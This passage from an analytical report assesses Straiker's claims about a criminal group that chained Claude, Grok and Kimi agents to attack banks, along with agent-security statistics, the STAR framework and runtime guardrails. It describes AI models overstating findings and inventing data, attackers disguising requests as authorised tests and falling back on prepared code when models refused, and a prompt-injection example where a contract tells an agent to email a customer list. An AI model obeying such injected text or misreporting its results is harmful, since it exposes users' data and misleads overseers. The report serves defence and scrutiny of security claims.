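The 270 reports don't show how many victims there were either, because reports of this kind list weaknesses in an organisation's systems, and a weakness may not be enough for an attacker to get in. Pidathala also says AI wrote all the reports. In November 2025, Anthropic said that its model Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data when it was used in a spying campaign. CyberCartel's models may have made similar mistakes, including about the previously unknown flaws, or "zero-days", that Straiker says the reports contain.

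### How automated the attacks were

According to Smith, Claude, running in Cursor, acted as the commander of CARLIY0S. It passed each objective to four other agents, which also used Claude. One studied the target, one wrote attack code and one suggested less obvious approaches. The fourth compared their proposals and chose a course of action.

Five agents using xAI's model Grok handled the stolen data. Straiker writes that these "miners" collected the database records, but Smith writes that they analysed data the system had already collected. The system also used Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but neither account specifies its role.

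The attackers presented their requests as authorised security tests, which some models accepted and others refused. When a model refused, the system used attack code from a file prepared in advance, so the attack could continue.

The strongest claim about automation is in the headline of The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks*. The article's summary says only that the group used agents "to automate cyberattacks". Pidathala gave the headline some support when he told Smith, "We did not see evidence of manual efforts", and said the prepared code was a fallback.

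Still, people chose the financial sector as a target, built the system, wrote its rules and devised the false story about authorised tests. They may also have approved attacks, corrected errors or decided what to do with stolen credentials. An AI-written report does not show whether a person stepped in before it was finished. The evidence supports the claim that individual attacks were highly automated, but not that the operation ran without people.

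Smith's description of the agents also comes from the group's scripts and settings, which show how the group meant the system to work. The settings listed the model Claude Fable 5, but Straiker could not confirm that the group had ever used it. As Pidathala said, "A configuration entry is not evidence of successful execution." The same caution applies to the debate among the agents. Straiker does not know why the group chose that design and did not test whether four agents worked better than one.

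Timestamped records of the prompts and commands would give a better answer. Anthropic had such records for a 2025 spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic could presumably make a similar estimate for CyberCartel's use of Claude, and xAI for its use of Grok.

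### Responses from AI companies and banks

Anthropic acted on Straiker's findings, but accounts differ on what it did. Smith, citing The Information, writes that it investigated and blocked the group's access to Claude. *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026), which El Punto Crítico reprinted from the news site Infobae, reports that Anthropic cancelled one compromised credential, as does Tribuna's *Una red vinculada a México usó Claude y Grok en ciberataques* (2026). If the group was using a key stolen from a legitimate customer, cancelling that key would not stop it from using another.

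Either action suggests Anthropic took the report seriously, but neither confirms the number of targets or the extent of the automation. Straiker says xAI was still investigating.

No bank, regulator or police force appears to have confirmed an attack publicly. Straiker did not name the banks, which protects them while they repair their systems but also keeps reporters from asking them what happened. El Punto Crítico cautions that the accusations and the scale of the damage need independent confirmation.

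### The "first of its kind" claim

Straiker says that, to its knowledge, its investigation is the first "of its kind" to document a criminal group's AI-run attacks from inside the group's own working environment. That description excludes earlier work such as Anthropic's 2025 spying case, because the group was state-sponsored and Anthropic observed it through its own service.

Criminals had also used AI agents before. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) includes a case in which criminals used coding agents to steal data and extort its owners. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes financially motivated individuals who used AI to keep up campaigns against multiple victims.

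In May 2026 the security company Trend Micro described a campaign by attackers in Latin America in which software sent the attackers' prompts to Claude and carried out attack commands based on its answers. Dark Reading (2026) reports that the targets included government bodies, financial companies, airlines and retailers, and that the attackers used AI at every stage. Trend Micro had first identified the campaign in late 2025.

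Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, also found the methods, scripts and prompt history of attackers who had failed to secure their servers. The material came from two campaigns in 2026, one against a transport organisation and public bodies in Mexico and Ecuador and the other against Brazil's financial sector. This access is similar to what Straiker describes.

People were more clearly in charge of those campaigns. In Mexico, attackers repeatedly failed to copy password files, and Unit 42 believes they asked language models for scripts to get around the problem. In Brazil, attackers tried nine versions of one tool within two hours. Unit 42 inferred some of the AI use from this trial and error and file names, so its evidence about the models' role is less direct than Straiker's.

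Unit 42 nevertheless writes that both groups used AI to "orchestrate" their operations, the same word Straiker uses for CyberCartel. Straiker's claim to be first is doubtful if the word includes people asking a model to repair their scripts. Trend Micro's campaign is the closer precedent if it means that agents choose and carry out the steps of an attack. Straiker adds an unusually detailed account of how one criminal group combined several companies' models in a single system.

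## The 2026 threat report and the defences Straiker proposes

Each of the investigations so far concerns one product, tool or criminal group. In July 2026 STAR Labs described the risk to companies more generally in its first threat report, *The Year Agents Entered The Workforce* (2026). Straiker (2026) announced on 14 July that STAR Labs researchers had run thousands of attack scenarios against working agents, and that more than 1,700 had succeeded. The report also presents a framework for defending agents and recommends five controls.

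### Shares of successful attacks

Successful attacks on coding agents reached remote code execution on the developer's machine in 36% of cases. Successful attacks on productivity agents, a group that includes Microsoft 365 Copilot and Comet, ended in silent exfiltration in 91% of cases.

Both percentages are shares of successful attacks. If researchers made 1,000 attempts against coding agents and 100 succeeded, 36% would mean 36 takeovers, or 3.6% of attempts, but if 600 succeeded, it would mean 216, or 21.6%. Straiker does not give the number of attempts for any type of agent, so a company cannot tell which case is closer. Even the overall success rate is very uncertain. If "thousands" of scenarios means between 2,000 and 9,000, between 19% and 85% of them succeeded.

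Straiker's methodology page, *How We Know This Is Real*, confusingly calls the headline numbers "successful-attack rates". It explains that researchers rated each exploit critical, high or medium for its impact, how easy it was to carry out and how reliably it could be repeated, using a scale modelled on CVSS, the security industry's standard for scoring flaws. Straiker does not report how many exploits received each rating or how often the researchers repeated each exploit.

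The report also doesn't explain how the team chose its attacks, except that it preferred finding new patterns across many agents to studying one agent in depth. This approach is useful for discovering flaws but poor for estimating how common they are. If the team spent an extra month looking for ways to run code through coding agents, the 36% would probably rise, even though the agents would be no less safe.

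The 91% figure may rest on very few attacks. When Straiker published the same percentage in April, it gave a sample size of 67, which would mean 61 attacks ended in exfiltration. The July report gives no new sample size. Even if the 67 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 96%. The press release also claims that these attacks "left no trace", which goes further than calling them silent. A user may notice nothing while the agent's logs still record the file it opened and the address it contacted.

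Straiker calls coding agents the "highest-risk deployment", but these figures are not enough to rank the types of agent by risk. That would require success rates for each type and some measure of the damage. For agents that companies build themselves, Straiker gives no percentage, only a warning that an attack on one could spread across the whole company.

One other figure is closer to a success rate. *A Map of Where Attacks Happen* reports that 75% of the agentic applications Straiker tested are vulnerable to injection. Straiker (2025) gave the same percentage in an August 2025 announcement of new product features. The company did not say either time how many applications it tested, and it does not mention a second round of tests, so the 2026 report probably repeats the old result. The 2025 figure covered both direct injection, in which the user types the hostile text, and indirect injection.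 An application could therefore count as vulnerable even if no attack through an outsider's document or email had succeeded against it.

### Vulnerable MCP servers

Straiker monitors more than 17,651 MCP servers and reports that 4,242 of them, about 24%, have at least one vulnerability. Straiker's *The Supply Chain Under Every AI Agent* rates 680 of the vulnerable servers critical, 1,231 high, 2,223 medium and 108 low. Servers rated critical or high make up about 11% of all those monitored.

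Straiker says it examines servers' code, behaviour and descriptions, but doesn't say how many of the flaws its researchers confirmed by exploiting them. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* used AI to search more than 19,000 repositories of MCP server code and found that only 4.1% of the flaws the AI reported were exploitable. It estimates that 3.1% to 8.6% of the repositories contain an exploitable flaw. The two companies may have examined different servers, but Straiker's 24% probably includes many flaws that an attacker could not use.

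Straiker also classes 28.6% of 130,667 MCP tools as high-risk, meaning they can read or write databases and files, connect to networks, or run code and commands. The label doesn't depend on flaws, so even a well-written database tool qualifies. The count is still useful to a company deciding which tools its agents need.

The figures for skills, the packaged instructions that agents load, are less consistent. Straiker cites an audit by the security firm Snyk that found prompt injection in roughly a third of the packages it analysed, and says its own study of the ClawHub marketplace "shows the same pattern". But Straiker found that only about 5% of the skills it analysed there were malicious or dangerous.

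### The STAR Framework

Straiker's STAR Framework divides every agent into four layers and recommends controls for each.

| Layer | What it includes | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Documents, memory and uploads | Treat all input as untrusted and check its origin |
| Model | The language model and its order of priority among instructions | Enforce that order and monitor for injection |
| Tools and MCP | Connected services and the servers that offer them | Verify servers and set permissions for each tool |
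| Application | The software that coordinates the agent | Require approval before irreversible actions |

The framework then applies the layers to coding agents, productivity agents and first-party agents. A company builds first-party agents for itself, and they work inside its systems with its authority.

Suppose an employee asks a productivity agent to summarise a supplier's contract, and a passage in the contract tells the agent to email the customer list to an outside address. At the data layer, software can record that the contract came from outside the company and mark its text as untrusted. It can't reject the contract for that reason, because suppliers' contracts always come from outside. At the model layer, the employee's request should take priority over anything in the document. If that works, the model summarises the passage and does not obey it.

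If the model does follow the instructions, permissions at the tool layer can still stop the theft. An agent permitted only to read the contract cannot send an email. Verifying the server is meant for attacks like the copied Oura server, and would not help here because the mail tool is genuine. Straiker advises companies to check a server's digital signature, which shows who published it, and to "pin" the server to one reviewed version so that an update cannot change it unnoticed. However, pinning also delays security fixes.

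Finally, the application can ask the employee to approve the email. This works if the employee reads the request, but people who receive dozens of requests a day may approve them out of habit. The request also has to come between the model's decision and the call to the tool. In Straiker's description, the tools carry out the instruction before the application layer turns it into a real-world action, so a request at the application layer would arrive after the email had been sent.

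Straiker itself has been inconsistent about which layer a weakness belongs to. Its original grid listed excessive account permissions for productivity agents under the tool layer, but a revised version moves them to the application layer. Defenders can still use the grid as a checklist if they don't expect each weakness to belong to only one layer.

### LAVA and the existing frameworks

The report's glossary uses "Language-Augmented Vulnerabilities in Applications" (LAVA) for ordinary software flaws combined with AI's ability to process language. One of Straiker's examples is an MCP tool with a database flaw that lets carefully written input run as a command. An outsider without direct access to the tool can put that input in something the agent reads, and the agent passes it on. The idea is useful because it explains how an agent can expose an old flaw that attackers previously couldn't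 reach.

Elsewhere Straiker defines LAVA more broadly, as any case in which an agent reads and follows harmful content. That is almost the same as the established term "indirect prompt injection". The report introduces LAVA under a heading about "naming what's new", although Straiker was already using the term in March 2025.

Several organisations had published guidance on these risks before Straiker did. OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues common software flaws, has top-ten lists of risks for both language model applications and agents. The lists cover prompt injection, tool misuse and compromised suppliers, and recommend limited permissions and human approval for risky actions. The more general AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, describes how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI risks, measure them and deal with them.

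Pidathala (2026) writes in *Agentic Security Needs Its Own Framework* that the STAR Framework supplements this work. He argues that the existing frameworks list what can go wrong but do not connect the parts of an agent with the setting it runs in. The connection is helpful because the same hostile document can do more damage through a coding agent than through an email assistant. But STAR's controls are mostly familiar, and a company that already follows OWASP's advice would need to change little.

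### From detection to limited permissions

Straiker's advice has changed since the HR assistant research of August 2025. *Data leak without a click*, a podcast episode about that research, lists the lessons as minimal permissions, runtime guardrails and continuous red teaming. At its product launch that month, Straiker emphasised detection more, promising that Defend AI would turn newly discovered attacks into guardrails that "neutralize threats". SC Media's *Novel Comet-targeted attack wipes Google Drive* reports that by December, after the Comet attack, Straiker's researchers were recommending protection for the model, the agent, its connectors and the instructions it reads.

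The July 2026 report recommends five controls. The first three are to treat outside content as untrusted, limit permissions to the task and have people approve irreversible actions. The fourth is to compare what an agent reads with what it does. The fifth, "agent-on-agent" security, has a second AI agent make much the same comparison. Straiker calls this control "the decisive one", and it is also what Defend AI provides.

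Six weeks later the company ranked its advice differently. Shrivastava (2026), in *You Can't Filter Your Way Out of Prompt Injection Attacks*, quotes Rob van der Veer, founder of OWASP's AI Exchange, who calls scanning input for malicious instructions "one of the least effective approaches". His example is a system for reporting software bugs, where users write instructions like "make it less red" that the agent is supposed to follow. A filter cannot identify malicious instructions from the words alone. Kurupati, Straiker's co-founder, adds that a filter strict enough to catch the attacks would also block too many ordinary requests.

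Shrivastava therefore advises companies to assume that some injections will work. The post's first recommendation is to tighten an agent's permissions automatically when untrusted material arrives, for instance by disabling certain commands. It also recommends giving agents narrow, short-lived access and having the application, not the agent, control who may do what. Kurupati illustrates the last point with an Instagram support chatbot that attackers could prompt to reset another user's password. Runtime detection comes after these measures on Shrivastava's list, although the July report called it decisive.

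The later order is better supported. The bug-report example shows why detection is hard, and limiting permissions works even when detection fails. Straiker also deserves credit for publishing advice that customers can largely follow without buying a guardrail.

### Runtime guardrails and the kill switch

Straiker's runtime guardrail, Defend AI, is meant to solve van der Veer's problem by examining the whole sequence of events, or "trace", rather than the text alone. The trace includes the user's request, the agent's reasoning, each tool call and each result. If an agent reads a normal bug report about changing a colour and then tries to open a file of passwords, the guardrail can block that step. Shrivastava says Straiker uses small, specialised models for this because running a leading general model on every step could cost more than the application it protects.

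Each check takes time. Straiker promised in 2025 that its guardrails would cause no delay, and now advertises a delay of under 300 milliseconds. An agent that needs 20 checks, one after another, could take up to six seconds longer to finish a task. That is acceptable for a long coding job but annoying in a conversation. Straiker's *Top 7 AI Runtime Security Platforms*, which ranks Straiker first, gives roughly 300 milliseconds as the limit for interactive agents.

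The guardrail can also fail. LiteLLM makes software for connecting applications to language models. According to its documentation, if Straiker's service does not respond, the software by default waits up to five seconds, tries twice more and then blocks the call. This is safer than the alternative of letting agents continue unprotected, but an outage at Straiker could stop a customer's agents.

False alarms are probably a larger problem. Straiker advertises a false-positive rate of 0.7%, which it calls "near-zero noise". If a company's agents generated 100,000 checks a day and ten involved real attacks, the guardrail would catch nearly all ten but also raise about 700 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 70 would be real.

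A guardrail blocks one action, but a manipulated agent may then try another route to the same goal. Defend AI's kill switch stops the agent itself. Parth Shah (2026), Straiker's head of product, writes in *The Agentic Kill Switch* that security staff can use it to take away an agent's tools, freeze its memory, suspend its session or shut down a whole group of agents.

This is most useful against an attack that continues for some time or spreads between agents. It would have done little to protect the HR assistant, which lost the login key in a single transfer. As Shrivastava points out, an agent has usually done the damage by the time an analyst opens the alert. An automatic switch would be faster, but a false alarm could interrupt a day's legitimate work.

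### The 98.1% detection rate

Straiker's sales material often gives Defend AI's "detection accuracy" as 98.1%. *Purpose-built for agentic AI security* defines the number as a true positive rate, the share of real attacks that the software catches. Defend AI therefore missed 1.9% of the attacks in the test. At that rate, if an attacker made 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.981<sup>100</sup>, or about 85%.

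Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who sees one message fail can rewrite it, which makes a later success more likely. But a security team that notices the first blocked message may shut the attacker out. The calculation shows only that a small miss rate offers limited protection when an attacker can easily try again.

Straiker's choice of test attacks is a more serious problem. Straiker presents the results as a grid of 13 attack techniques, such as role play and scrambled spelling, and 13 kinds of harm, such as profanity, hate speech, drugs and bioweapons. Most of these combinations test whether someone can get a chatbot to produce forbidden content, so they are weak evidence of whether Defend AI would notice a polite email that leads an agent to delete files. Shrivastava criticises this practice, writing that teams often measure direct injection and report the result as protection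 against indirect injection.

Straiker separately claims 99% detection for coding agents but does not describe the test. It says human analysts verified the malicious samples in its benchmark and the harmless ones came from real customer traffic, which is good practice, but it does not say how many samples there were. In *When AI Agents Ship by Default, Security Has to Run in Production*, Chandrasekar (2025) announced improvements to Defend AI's accuracy but wrote, "We won't go deep into methodology here".

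An older set of results contains an error. Straiker's *AI and Agentic Threat Detection* reports 98% accuracy on attacks against agents, with false negative and false positive rates of 1% each. It defines the false negative rate as the share of real attacks missed and the false positive rate as the share of harmless cases flagged. If both were 1%, accuracy would be 99%, not 98%. The three numbers add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of all the cases in the test. In that case, the share of attacks missed could be much higher than 1%. If attacks made up a tenth of the cases, for example, it would be 10%.

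The type of test can greatly affect such results. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports that attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time when the attacker sent one message and 24.68% over a longer conversation. Cisco tested models rather than guardrails, but a guardrail's detection rate presumably also depends on the attacks used.

No independent test of Defend AI appears to be public. Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture* compares 24 products of this kind using vendors' websites and other public sources, but it lists lab results for products such as Cisco AI Defense as pending. Straiker cites a third-party evaluation that gave competitors, including Lakera, accuracies of 72.9% to 90.2%, but does not name the evaluator or say whether Defend AI was given the same test.

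### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, because language models do not reliably separate instructions from data. OpenAI wrote the same month that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams against people. According to Rotalabs' *Prompt injection still unsolved*, research by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind found that defences fail against attackers who adapt to them.

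Willison argued in 2022 that a defence that works 99% of the time is inadequate for security, because someone will eventually find an attack that gets through. He also pointed out that a company has to retest whenever it changes models, since a new model may interpret the same text differently.

The usual reply, made in IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks*, is that a company can reduce both the chance of a successful attack and the damage it does. Suppose a model follows 10% of hostile instructions and a guardrail misses 1.9% of them. If these failures were independent, 0.19% of attempts would get past both, and an attacker making 100 attempts would have about a 17% chance of success, compared with 85% against the guardrail alone. The real benefit is probably smaller, because a message that looks enough like ordinary work to get past the model may get past the guardrail too.

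Permissions do not have this weakness. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* argues that the people who design a system of agents, not those who train the models, should decide how far to trust each piece of data. If the designers give the contract-reading agent no way to send anything out, it cannot leak the customer list, however convincing the contract is. The employee would then have to send the summary to colleagues by hand.
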